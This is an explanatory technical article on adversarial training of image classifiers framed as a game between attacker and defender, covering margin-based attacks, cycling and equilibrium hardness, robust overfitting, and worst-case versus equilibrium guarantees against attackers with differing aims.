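
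### Attacking the margin instead

Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different target. If $f_\theta(x)_j$ is the network's score for label $j$ and $y$ is the correct label, they define

$$M_\theta(x,y)_j = f_\theta(x)_j - f_\theta(x)_y$$

This is the lead of wrong label $j$ over the correct one. The network makes a mistake exactly when some wrong label has a positive lead. So if the attacker finds the change $\eta$ and wrong label $j$ that give the largest lead, the attack succeeds when that lead is positive, and otherwise no change in the attack set can fool the network on this picture. Unlike the error rate, the lead varies smoothly enough for the attacker to follow its gradient.

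The defender can go on minimising cross-entropy, which gives training two levels:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\eta^*),\,y)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \eta^* \in \arg\max_{\eta \in S}\;\max_{j\neq y}\; M_\theta(x+\eta,\,y)_j$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and $S$ is the attack set. Robey and colleagues call this a non-zero-sum game because the two players optimise different formulas. Their real aims are still strictly opposed, since the attacker wants errors and the defender wants to avoid them. The term therefore doesn't imply that the attacker has aims of its own, as a seller or terrorist does.

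The BETA algorithm (for "best targeted attack") runs a separate projected gradient search for each wrong label, maximizing that label's lead over the correct label instead of the loss. It then keeps the change that produces the largest lead. In BETA adversarial training, the developer updates the network on the changed pictures. With ten classes, this takes nine searches per picture, compared with one in ordinary adversarial training.

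As in ordinary adversarial training, the guarantee holds only if the search finds the true maximum. BETA corrects the attacker's objective, but failing to find an attack still doesn't prove that an image is safe.

Robey and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network classified correctly. "Best" is the version that did best on held-out pictures during training, and "last" is the final version. APGD is a variant of the projected gradient attack that adjusts its step size automatically.

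| Attack used in training | Untouched, best | 40-step attack, best | 40-step attack, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 steps | 83.7 | 45.9 | 39.5 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

At their best, the two networks with 10-step training are almost equally robust. If the wrong target had been the main problem with standard training, correcting it should have helped much more. The networks differ clearly at the end of training, when the standard network has lost several points and the BETA networks have lost almost nothing. Training with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues failed here, as it had for Mądry and colleagues. At the end of that training, the network classified 94% of pictures correctly under the one-step attack but none under APGD.

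BETA did well as a test of trained networks. Robey and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, on nine leading networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. BETA took 30 steps and AutoAttack took 100 with several restarts, yet their estimates of each network's accuracy differed by at most 0.17 percentage points, and BETA was about five times faster on average. But one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which also targets specific wrong labels, did at least as well as BETA on all nine networks when limited to 30 steps, so targeting one wrong label at a time may explain most of BETA's success.

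The best of the nine networks classified 70.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under AutoAttack. That figure is from 2023 and is not the current record. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% under a weaker test. Much of the later work used larger networks, and Balcan and colleagues note that some developers added artificial pictures from generative models to the training data. These figures are upper limits on true worst-case accuracy, because a better attack could lower them. Nobody can compute the value of the game for networks of this size, so nobody knows how far these networks are from the best possible defence.

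### Why taking turns can fail

Even if both players could find perfect moves, taking turns might not lead them to an equilibrium. Balcan and colleagues prove this for the linear game described earlier. In that game, a feature is non-robust if the attacker can move it far enough to erase the average difference between the two classes. The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features. The defender minimises the hinge loss plus a small penalty on large weights, where the hinge loss is $\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x)$ for an input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$ and weights $w$.

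The worst attack on a linear classifier nudges every feature as far as it can against the correct label, as in the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for adversarial examples:

$$\delta(x,y) = -\,y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

Every point in a class therefore moves the same way. In each round, the attacker applies this formula to the latest classifier, and the defender then finds the best classifier for the attacked data.

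An example with one feature shows what goes wrong. Suppose the feature is $+1$ for the positive class and $-1$ for the negative class, and the attacker can move it by up to 2. The defender starts with a weight of $1/3$. The next table follows the positive class, and the negative class is its mirror image.

| Round | Weight under attack | Feature after the attack | Defender's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
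| 1 | $1/3$ | $1-2=-1$ | $-1$ |
| 2 | $-1$ | $1+2=3$ | $1/3$ |
| 3 | $1/3$ | $1-2=-1$ | $-1$ |

In round 1, the attacker moves each class to where the other one started. The feature still separates the classes perfectly, but in reverse, so the defender's best response is a negative weight. The attacker then pushes each class back past its starting point, and the defender needs a positive weight again. This cycle repeats forever, and after every odd round the classifier misclassifies all the clean data.

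The first theorem of Balcan and colleagues generalises this behaviour. If the weight on a non-robust feature is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and vice versa. The weights could still converge by shrinking towards zero as they change sign. To rule this out, Balcan and colleagues consider data with one robust feature that is right with probability $p$ and many weak features whose averages are less than half of $\varepsilon$. Together, the weak features carry so much information about the label that the defender keeps relying on them. With enough weak features and a large enough penalty on weights, the classifier never converges.

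The game still has an equilibrium. In the one-feature case, the defender gives the feature a weight of 0, and the attacker moves the feature to 0 for both classes. The defender then gains nothing from using the feature because it carries no information, and the attacker gains nothing from moving it elsewhere because the classifier ignores it. In this equilibrium the attacker moves the feature by 1, although it could move it by 2. Moving it by 2 would give the defender a new pattern to learn.

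The worst-case hinge loss in this example is $1+w$ for a positive weight and $1+3|w|$ for a negative one. It is 1 at equilibrium, but the weights in the cycle, $1/3$ and $-1$, have worst-case losses of $4/3$ and 4. Starting from $1/3$, a small step toward the defender's best response lowers the worst-case loss, as Danskin's theorem implies. The defender overshoots by going all the way to $-1$ before the attacker can respond.

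Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training, in which the attacker and defender take turns, with a method they call optimal adversarial training. It puts the formula for the worst attack into the defender's loss and minimises the result directly, so the attack changes along with the weights. They prove that this method gives non-robust features no weight. On artificial data with 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time, alternating training produced a classifier that got every clean input right and every attacked input wrong. The direct method scored 70% on both because it used only the robust feature and lost all the information in the weak ones.

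They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, allowing attacks to change each pixel by about a quarter of its range. After 10 rounds, with five gradient steps by the defender in each, accuracy under attack was about 80% for the direct method and 20% for alternating training. With only one step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. A second step lowered the accuracy of alternating training by about 10 percentage points, and a third brought the drop to almost 20. Developers of deep networks normally update the network once and then attack it afresh, which is close to the one-step case. The theorem about endless cycling is therefore less relevant to their usual practice than it first seems.

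The direct method can't simply replace that practice, because nobody has a formula for the worst attack on a deep network.

### Can averaging stop the cycling?

Balcan and colleagues mention a remedy from the theory of repeated games. A player's regret is the difference between how it did on average and how it would have done with the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the defender's and attacker's randomised strategies in round $t$, let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be their averages over $T$ rounds, and suppose neither player's regret exceeds $r$. In a zero-sum game with value $v$ and expected loss $L$,

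$$\max_q L(\bar p, q) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(p_t,q_t) + r \;\le\; \min_p L(p,\bar q) + 2r \;\le\; v + 2r$$

The first step uses the attacker's low regret, and the second uses the defender's. The last step holds because no attacker strategy can guarantee more than $v$. So if regret shrinks towards zero, the defender's average strategy approaches the best possible guarantee, but its strategy in the final round may not. Balcan and colleagues cite a proof by Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) that when both players use one well-known family of low-regret methods, their actual moves cycle.

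Players who respond only to the latest move can miss the equilibrium even when their moves are averaged. In the one-feature game, the defender's hinge loss alternates between $4/3$ and 4, averaging about 2.7 per round. A constant weight of 0 would have lost only 1 per round, so the defender's regret per round never shrinks. Drawing at random from the two classifiers it cycles between gives a worst-case loss of 2, twice the loss at equilibrium. Low-regret methods do better because they take the whole history into account.

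For deep networks, the defender's average strategy is a random draw from all the networks that training has passed through. Xie and colleagues reject two earlier algorithms with convergence guarantees because both have to store every past strategy of both players. Their own convergence proof also relies on averages over time. To get the $1/T$ rate, they let the networks' parameters change at a speed proportional to $1/T^2$. Over a run of length $T$, each network therefore moves a distance of order $1/T$, which is tiny when $T$ is large. The proof also starts with networks spread over the whole parameter space. Nearly all the progress comes from shifting probability towards the good ones, which is impossible with the two to four networks that Xie and colleagues were able to train.

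In their experiments, they also shortened the history that the attacker responds to until it contained only the current mixture. A mixture of four networks classified 49.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under the combined attack, a small improvement over the 47.6% for standard training. Each training step took about four times as long.

### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

Work on computational complexity suggests that no algorithm can quickly avoid these problems in every game. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) begins with a small game that has no equilibrium unless the players randomise. One player picks $x$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $(x-y)^2$, and the other picks $y$ between 0 and 1 to maximise it. The minimiser wants to match $y$, while the maximiser wants to move away from $x$, so no pair of fixed choices suits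 both. The paper proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a smooth game of this general kind has even an approximate equilibrium without randomising.

A much weaker requirement is an approximate local equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount by moving a short distance. Such equilibria always exist if the distance is short enough given how smooth the loss is, but finding one is PPAD-complete. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. Computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary finite game is among the hardest problems in the class.

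Minimising a loss without an opponent is far easier than finding a local equilibrium. Gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to $L/\alpha$, where $L$ measures how sharply the gradient can change and $\alpha$ is the permitted error. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that any method that can only evaluate the loss and its gradient sometimes needs exponentially many evaluations to find a local equilibrium. This result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about complexity classes.

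Their proof did not cover adversarial training, because it used coupled constraints, meaning that one player's choice limits what the other may choose. In adversarial training, the attack set stays the same whatever parameters the defender picks. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) gives a simpler and stronger proof, but for the same kind of constraint.

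Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, closed the gap by proving that the problem is still PPAD-hard when each player's options are independent of the other's. Such proofs usually build a game in which one player imitates the other. In a zero-sum game, if one player gains by getting closer, the other gains by moving away, so they needed a different construction. They also connect the result to cycling. A developer minimising a loss alone can lower it with each small step, so the search can't keep returning to the same place. With two opposed players, the search can cycle because no such quantity has to fall at each step.

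*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) cites work from the same year showing that the problem remains PPAD-hard for quadratic losses, and that the exponential lower bound on evaluations also holds with independent constraints. Those proofs use many variables, whereas the paper itself proves a weaker form of hardness for games with only two.

These theorems all concern the hardest games of a given type, and the game for a particular network and set of pictures could be much easier. For example, the linear game of Balcan and colleagues lacks the structure that standard algorithms require, yet the formula for the worst attack turns it into an ordinary minimisation. A defender also doesn't need an equilibrium, only parameters with a low worst-case loss. For deep networks, however, checking that loss requires finding the worst attack, which is itself a hard problem.

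### Robust overfitting

A network can also do well against attacks on its training pictures and badly against attacks on new ones. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, partway through training. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked training pictures then keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test pictures falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this in 2020 as robust overfitting. Robust overfitting explains the drop from the best to the last version of the standard network in the BETA experiments.

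*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured the drop with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, a standard network's accuracy against the attack fell from a peak of 47.5% to 42.3% after 200 passes through the training data, and a larger network's fell from 51.9% to 45.9%. They interpret this as the game losing its balance when the learning rate is lowered, because the trainer can then memorise the details that the attacker adds to each picture, which it can't do at a high rate.

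To test this, they saved attacked pictures that had fooled the network at the 60th pass and showed them to later versions. Those versions classified most of the pictures correctly if the learning rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% if it had not.

Memorising these pictures doesn't help the network, and it also does harm. Suppose the attacker adds faint dog-like details to a training picture of a cat, and the network calls it a dog. The trainer then forces the network to answer "cat", so it learns to associate those dog-like details with cats. An attacker can now add more of the same details to a new picture of a dog and get the answer "cat". If this explanation is right, a network that often mistakes one class for another in training should often make the reverse mistake in testing. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between the two kinds of mistake grew steadily after the learning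 rate was cut and stayed close to zero when it wasn't.

They also found, unexpectedly, that overfitting was mild with weak training attacks, worst when each pixel could change by about 10 of the 255 brightness steps, and milder again with stronger attacks. Weak attacks add few misleading details to memorise, and very strong ones add more than the trainer can handle.

Their remedy, ReBAT, weakens the trainer by cutting the learning rate less sharply and penalising the network when its predictions differ from those of a running average of its past versions. The smaller network then reached 51.1% accuracy on attacked pictures at its best checkpoint and 51.2% at the end of training, with about the same accuracy on untouched pictures as standard training's best checkpoint. Strengthening the attacker after the learning-rate cut also helped, but an attack that could change each pixel by 16 steps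 kept the network from learning useful features.

Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the attacker's use of cross-entropy, because the overfitting almost disappeared when they trained with BETA. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues' ReBAT removes the overfitting even though its attacker still maximises cross-entropy. BETA also searches for a separate attack for each wrong label, so it may help just because it is a stronger attacker.

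Wang and colleagues use "balance" to mean that accuracy under attack stays level during training, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Accuracy can stay level while the two players cycle, or when neither can do better with small steps but might with larger ones. Even a true equilibrium on the training images would guarantee nothing about new images unless the developer had enough data for the two sets to be alike.

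## Which guarantees survive when the attacker has other aims?

Suppose training has found the worst-case strategy, but the attacker is a seller who wants higher grades and doesn't care about other mistakes. Let $L(p,q)$ be the defender's expected loss and $G(p,q)$ the attacker's expected utility when the defender plays $p$ and the attacker plays $q$. In a zero-sum game $G = L$, but here $G$ can be any function. We still define $v$ as $\min_p \max_q L(p,q)$, and $p^*$ is the worst-case strategy that achieves it.

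### Three bounds on the defender's loss

The worst-case limit described earlier takes one line to prove. For every attacker strategy $q$,

$$L(p^*,q) \;\le\; \max_{q'} L(p^*,q') \;=\; v$$

The attacker's utility doesn't appear in this line, so the limit holds whatever the attacker wants. The idea goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, which Ismail (2014) quotes in *Maximin equilibrium* on the amount a player can get "irrespective of what his opponent does". A defender who knows nothing about $G$ can't guarantee a better result than $v$, because the attacker's utility may be exactly $L$.

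The loss is also at most $v$ at every Nash equilibrium. If $(\hat p,\hat q)$ is an equilibrium, the defender can't gain by switching from $\hat p$ to $p^*$, so

$$L(\hat p,\hat q) \;\le\; L(p^*,\hat q) \;\le\; v$$

This proof needs only the defender's half of the equilibrium. It works even if $\hat q$ is a poor choice for the attacker.

The last bound runs the other way. If $G$ and $L$ never differ by more than $e$, an attacker who best-responds does nearly as much damage as a strictly opposed one. Let the defender play any $p$, let $\hat q$ be the attacker's best response, and let $q'$ be the attack that would hurt the defender most. Then

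$$L(p,\hat q) \;\ge\; G(p,\hat q)-e \;\ge\; G(p,q')-e \;\ge\; L(p,q')-2e \;\ge\; v-2e$$

The second step holds because the attacker prefers $\hat q$ to $q'$, and the last because no $p$ has a worst-case loss below $v$. With $v = 0.40$ and $e = 0.02$, for example, the loss at any Nash equilibrium lies between 0.36 and 0.40, so a defender who learned the attacker's exact utility could bring the loss at most 0.04 below $v$. But an attacker who falls short of the best response by 0.1 could leave the loss another 0.1 lower.

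None of these proofs uses von Neumann's theorem. They also hold for a defender restricted to a single network, if $v$ is defined as the smallest worst-case loss a single network can achieve. But if the restricted game has no equilibrium, the result about equilibria is vacuous.

### Which changes to the attacker's utility make no difference?

An attacker choosing a best response compares the values of $G$ for different attacks while $p$ stays fixed. Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding a term that depends only on the defender's choice, doesn't change their order. So a seller who dislikes it when the marketplace's classifier is strict attacks in the same way as one who doesn't mind. The cost of mounting an attack can change the order, because it depends on which attack the seller chooses.

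The defender can therefore rewrite $G$ in either of these ways before measuring $e$, and should pick the version closest to $L$. If an attacker's utility is $5L+3$, the defender can rewrite it as $L$, so $e$ is 0 and the attacker is in effect strictly opposed.

For many partly opposed attackers, though, no rewriting makes $e$ small. For example, a seller might be able to get the classifier to grade a medium-quality item as low, medium or high. The grades "low" and "medium" are equally useless to the seller, but the marketplace's loss is 1 for "low" and 0 for "medium". Any rewritten utility still gives those two grades the same value, so it must differ from the loss by at least 1/2 for one of them. The lower bound is then at most $v-1$, which can't be positive because $v$ can't exceed 1. Since an error rate can't be negative anyway, the bound gives no information, and knowing the seller's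 aims might help the defender a lot.

### Conditions behind the worst-case limit

The limit covers only attacks in the attack set. The attackers in Ehrenberg and colleagues' work meet this condition by definition, because they can make the same changes to a picture as the standard adversary and differ only in what they want. A real seller, however, has no reason to keep a change invisible. Cropping a scratch out of a photograph may serve the seller better than changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$, and training against small pixel changes does not guarantee protection against cropping.

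An attacker with particular aims may also choose which pictures to submit. Ehrenberg and colleagues mention someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic and gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from other changes. If a network misclassifies 20% of attacked signs overall and stop signs make up 5% of the data, it could be misclassifying every stop sign. The limit applies to the average loss over the signs that normally turn up, so it doesn't hold for an attacker who tampers only with stop signs.

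The loss must also reflect the harm that the attacker causes. An error rate counts all mistakes equally. If selling a medium item as high quality costs the marketplace ten times as much as selling it as low, an error rate of at most 0.2 limits the expected cost only to twice that of the cheaper mistake. If the harm is never more than $k$ times the loss, a limit of $v$ on the loss limits the harm to $kv$. This limit does not cover harm that the loss leaves out.

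Finally, the defender must have solved the min-max problem. A defender who stops at some other strategy $p$ is guaranteed only the weaker bound $\max_q L(p,q)$, and tests of a large network may underestimate this bound.

In Ehrenberg and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, attackers with narrower aims did less damage, as the theory predicts. An adversarially trained network misclassified 54.5% of pictures when the attacker gained from any wrong label, though that figure is only an estimate of the worst case. When the attacker gained from only three wrong labels per class, the error rate averaged 41.5% over many choices of the three. With one such label per class it averaged 30.1%, and with no attack it was 20.2%.

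### The two classifiers when one attack is worth less

In the earlier game, classifier $F_B$ is immune to attack B and is always fooled by C, and $F_C$ is the reverse. Suppose that a successful B is worth 1 to the attacker but a successful C is worth only $w$, between 0 and 1. The defender still loses 1 when either attack succeeds.

Let the players move at the same time, with the defender running $F_B$ with probability $p$. Attack B then has an expected utility of $1-p$ for the attacker, and attack C has $wp$. If one were larger, the attacker would always use that attack, the defender would switch to the classifier immune to it, and the cycle would start again. So at equilibrium they are equal:

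$$1-p = wp \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{1+w}$$

The defender must also be willing to randomise, which requires $F_B$ and $F_C$ to give the same expected loss. If the attacker uses B with probability $q$, these losses are $1-q$ and $q$ respectively, so they are equal only at $q = 1/2$. The attacker therefore still uses each attack half the time, and the defender's expected loss is still $1/2$.

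| Worth of C to the attacker ($w$) | Probability of $F_B$ ($p$) | Probability of attack B ($q$) | Defender's loss | Attacker's utility | Largest loss possible with this $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/4 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 4/5 |

The attacker doesn't use C less as its interest in C falls, because its probabilities have to keep the defender indifferent between the two classifiers, and that depends only on the defender's losses. The defender's probabilities have to keep the attacker indifferent, so they change with $w$. The defender ends up choosing $p$ to hold down the attacker's utility, which brings the defender no benefit in this game.

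The last column shows the difference between a guarantee and an equilibrium outcome. At $w = 1/4$, the defender runs $F_B$ 80% of the time and expects to lose $1/2$. If the attacker instead values both attacks equally and knows $p$, its best response is C and the defender loses $4/5$. With the worst-case strategy $p = 1/2$, the defender would have lost $1/2$ to either attacker.

The attacker can also secure its equilibrium utility, $w/(1+w)$, whatever the defender does, by using B with probability $w/(1+w)$. John Harsanyi called such games "unprofitable", because equilibrium play gives neither player more than they could have secured alone. Ismail reports that Harsanyi recommended the worst-case strategies in these games, and that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler leaned the same way without being sure. By 1985 Aumann found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".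 For this defender, the argument for the worst-case strategy is strong when the players move simultaneously, but weaker if the attacker sees $p$ before choosing.

In some games, worst-case play is better still. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, construct games in which both players do strictly better when each uses a worst-case strategy than in any Nash equilibrium. They prove that such games exist whenever both players have at least two choices and one has at least three, and that small changes to the payoffs don't destroy the effect. The effect requires the opponent to use a worst-case strategy too, which a defender can't arrange. The result that equilibrium loss never exceeds $v$ is still no reason to prefer the equilibrium strategy, because the worst-case strategy never loses more than $v$ either and may lose less than the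 equilibrium strategy.

The value of C can also show how much the lower bound depends on careful measurement. At $w = 0.8$, comparing $G$ and $L$ directly gives $e = 0.2$ and guarantees the attacker's best response a loss of only 0.1. Rewriting $G$ in the best way brings $e$ down to

$$e = \frac{1-w}{2(1+w)} \approx 0.056$$

and raises the bound to about 0.39, not far below $v = 0.5$. At $w = 1/3$ even the best rewriting gives a bound of 0.

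### Several equilibria with different losses

A slightly larger game, which adapts an example of Ismail's to the two classifiers, shows what else can go wrong. Here $w = 1/2$, and the attacker has a third attack, D, which makes the picture so dark that both classifiers get it wrong. D is worth nothing to the attacker, because nobody buys an item they can't see. The defender can also send every picture to a human checker, which stops all three attacks but brings 0.9 times the loss of a mistake. Each cell gives the defender's loss and then the attacker's utility.

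| | Attack B | Attack C | Attack D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender runs $F_B$ | 0, 0 | 1, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Defender runs $F_C$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Human checker | 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0 |

The old equilibrium still holds. The defender runs $F_B$ two thirds of the time, so B and C are each worth 1/3 to the attacker and D is worth 0. The attacker therefore never uses D, and the defender loses $1/2$. But there is a second equilibrium, in which the defender always uses the checker, the attacker always uses D, and the defender loses 0.9. The checker is the best response to D, and the attacker can't gain by switching because no attack succeeds against the checker. The defender's loss therefore depends on which equilibrium the players reach, whereas in a zero-sum game it would be the same in every equilibrium.

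The worst-case strategy is to use the human checker, with $v = 0.9$. A cautious defender would pay for the checker forever to stop an attack that doesn't benefit the attacker.

The equilibria are not interchangeable. If the defender plays the strategy from the equilibrium with B and C, and the attacker plays D from the other equilibrium, the loss is 1, which is more than $v$. Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe this as a general weakness of Nash equilibrium outside zero-sum games, because a player can do worse than by playing safe unless the players coordinate on the same equilibrium. An attacker and a defender are unlikely to coordinate.

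Sometimes the defender has only one equilibrium strategy and still can't predict the loss. If $w = 0$ in the original two-classifier game, the defender always runs $F_B$. Attack B fails and attack C gains the attacker nothing, so the attacker is indifferent between them. Any probability of B from 1/2 to 1 gives an equilibrium, and the defender's loss falls from 1/2 to 0 as that probability rises. Korzhyk and colleagues give a security example with two targets. The defender always guards the first, and the attacker gains equally from attacking either. In one equilibrium the attacker always chooses the guarded target. In another, the attacker chooses the unguarded target a third of the time, which is worse for the defender.

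### Repeated play and computation

In a zero-sum game, the average strategies of two players with low regret approach a Nash equilibrium. Whatever the attacker's aim, a defender whose regret is at most $r$ still has an average loss of at most $v + r$, so half of the earlier proof holds. The other half requires the attacker to have low regret measured in the defender's loss. An attacker with low regret about $G$ may have ignored many opportunities to cause damage, so the defender's average strategy may never have been tested against seriously damaging attacks.

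The game with the human checker shows how the players' average strategies can fail to be an equilibrium. Suppose the players alternate between the game's two equilibria. The defender loses 0.7 per round on average. It would have lost 0.75 by always running $F_B$ or always running $F_C$, and 0.9 by always using the checker, so it has no regret. The attacker has none either. But the attacker plays D half the time on average, even though D gains it nothing against the defender's average strategy and B and C each gain it something. The average strategies are therefore not best responses to each other.

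Low-regret play does approach a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint distribution over both players' choices from which neither player would gain by switching to one fixed choice. Cai, Candogan and colleagues prove in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that these equilibria reduce to Nash equilibria in a class of many-player games that includes two-player zero-sum games. When the players are not strictly opposed, there may be many more coarse correlated equilibria, as the example of the alternating players shows.

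Finding an equilibrium also becomes harder. Linear programming, a standard fast method for optimising under linear constraints, solves any finite zero-sum game, but finding an equilibrium in general two-player games is PPAD-complete. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that a player can still find their worst-case strategy by linear programming, using only their own payoffs. This helps little with deep networks, because there are far too many networks and attacks to list.

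### How close is a game to zero-sum?

Several classes of games keep some of these lost properties. The narrowest class, strictly competitive games, adds almost nothing to zero-sum games. A game is strictly competitive if, whenever both players change their randomised strategies, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, prove that in every such game $G = aL + c$ for some positive number $a$ and some number $c$. Every such game is therefore a zero-sum game in different units, although textbooks often present the class as a generalisation. Aumann had stated the result in 1987, but Adler and colleagues found no published proof. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extend it to games with infinitely many choices, as long as each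 player's expected payoff is linear in both players' randomised strategies.

The requirement about randomised strategies matters because two players can disagree about every pair of outcomes and still not be strictly opposed. Suppose three outcomes give the defender losses of 0, 1 and 2 and the attacker payoffs of 0, 1 and 10. The defender is indifferent between a certain loss of 1 and an even chance of losing 0 or 2, but the attacker much prefers the gamble. An attacker who cares mostly about severe failures is therefore not strictly opposed to a defender who cares about the average loss.

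Strategically zero-sum games are a wider class, introduced by Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*. The defender's behaviour doesn't change if we add a term to the loss that depends only on the attacker's choice, just as the attacker's doesn't change with a term that depends only on the defender's. A game belongs to the class if positive scaling and terms of these two kinds can turn it into a zero-sum game. In symbols, there must be positive numbers $s$ and $t$ such that for every defender choice $i$ and attacker choice $j$

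$$t\,G_{ij} - s\,L_{ij} = R_i + C_j$$

The two-classifier game passes the test with $t = 2$ and $s = 1+w$. The left side is then 0 when the defender's classifier is immune to the attack, $w-1$ when $F_B$ is attacked with C, and $1-w$ when $F_C$ is attacked with B. Setting $R = 0$ for $F_B$, $R = 1-w$ for $F_C$, $C = 0$ for attack B and $C = w-1$ for attack C gives the correct value in all four cases. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, so they are interchangeable and easy to compute, and low-regret players can reach them.

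However, adding $C_j$ to the loss changes which strategy is safest, even though it leaves the defender's best responses unchanged. The safest strategy is $p = 1/(1+w)$ in the rewritten game and $p = 1/2$ in the real one. A defender who solved the rewritten game would be wrong to treat its value as a limit on real losses. Moulin and Vial characterise the class differently, as exactly the games in which no scheme from a broad family for coordinating the players' random choices can improve on an equilibrium where both players play every action with positive probability.

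Security games can fall outside the class. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a defender who can guard one of three targets. The attacker gains 1 from any unguarded target, but catching the attacker reduces the defender's loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the target. Guarding each target with equal probability minimizes the attacker's expected gain, but it guarantees the defender an average reduction of only 1/3, because the attacker may choose the target where a capture reduces the loss least. Guarding the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 guarantees an average reduction of 6/11 whichever target the attacker chooses. In a zero-sum game, minimizing the attacker's gain also minimizes the defender's loss. Here the two goals require different coverage, and no rewriting of the permitted kind removes the difference.

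The two players' interests may even coincide on a particular move. In another of their examples, both gain when the attacker leaves a heavily defended, sensitive target for an undefended one that matters little to the defender.

Kannan and Theobald, in *Games of fixed rank*, propose a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no test. The rank of a game is the rank of its table of differences $G_{ij}-L_{ij}$, which is the smallest number of products of the form $a_i b_j$ that sum to the table. Zero-sum games have rank 0. The two-classifier game has rank 1 when $w$ is below 1, because its only nonzero difference is $w-1$, in the entry for $F_B$ and C.

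An equilibrium can still be found efficiently in a rank-1 game, where $G_{ij} = L_{ij} + a_i b_j$. *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (Adsul, Garg and colleagues, 2018) does this by guessing $\lambda$, the defender's average value of $a_i$. The attacker's extra term is then $\lambda b_j$. Adding this term to the defender's loss makes the game zero-sum, so linear programming can solve it, and doesn't change the defender's behaviour, because the term depends only on the attacker's choice. If the average of $a_i$ in the solution differs from $\lambda$, the guess was wrong, and a binary search narrows it down.

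In the two-classifier game, $\lambda$ is a guess at $p$. With $w = 1/4$, the zero-sum game for a given guess has the solution $p = \tfrac12(1 + \tfrac34\lambda)$. A guess of 0.5 gives about 0.69, so the guess is too low, and a guess of 0.9 gives about 0.84, so that guess is too high. A guess of 0.8 gives 0.8, which is the equilibrium in the table above.

You can find one equilibrium without knowing how many others there are. von Stengel (2012), in *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria*, constructs rank-1 games with $n$ choices per player and $2^n-1$ equilibria, so a game with ten choices per player can have 1,023. Above rank 1, the computational advantage also seems to disappear. *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2014) proves that finding an equilibrium is as hard for games of rank 3 or more as for general games, and Adsul and colleagues cite a claim that the same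 is true of rank 2.

However, rank is a poor measure of hostility. In one of Kannan and Theobald's examples, each player picks a whole number from 1 to $d$, and both want the two numbers to be as close as possible. This game is purely cooperative and has at least $2d-1$ equilibria, but after harmless rewriting it has rank 1, the same as the two-classifier game. So a low rank can make a game easier to solve, but it doesn't imply that the attacker is nearly opposed to the defender. The number $e$ measures how close the attacker is to being fully opposed, but not how hard the game is to solve.

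## What does the defender gain by moving first?

In the two-classifier game, the defender's equilibrium strategy did no better than the worst-case strategy and carried more risk. That comparison assumed both players move at the same time. But a deployed model stays in place while attackers study it, and they can try several attacks before settling on one. Terrorists prepare similarly. Korzhyk and colleagues cite a training manual as evidence that terrorists gather much of their planning information from public sources. A Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits first and the attacker responds, often fits such cases better.

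The attacker also needs to know less in a Stackelberg game. It only has to learn the probabilities with which the defender chooses each action, whereas in simultaneous play it has to work them out from the defender's losses. The defender still has to know the attacker's utility, which it rarely knows exactly.

### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

As before, $L(p,q)$ is the defender's expected loss and $G(p,q)$ is the attacker's expected utility. Let $BR(p)$ be the set of attacker strategies that maximise $G$ when the defender commits to $p$. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender's loss is

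$$v_S \;=\; \min_{p}\;\min_{q\in BR(p)} L(p,q)$$

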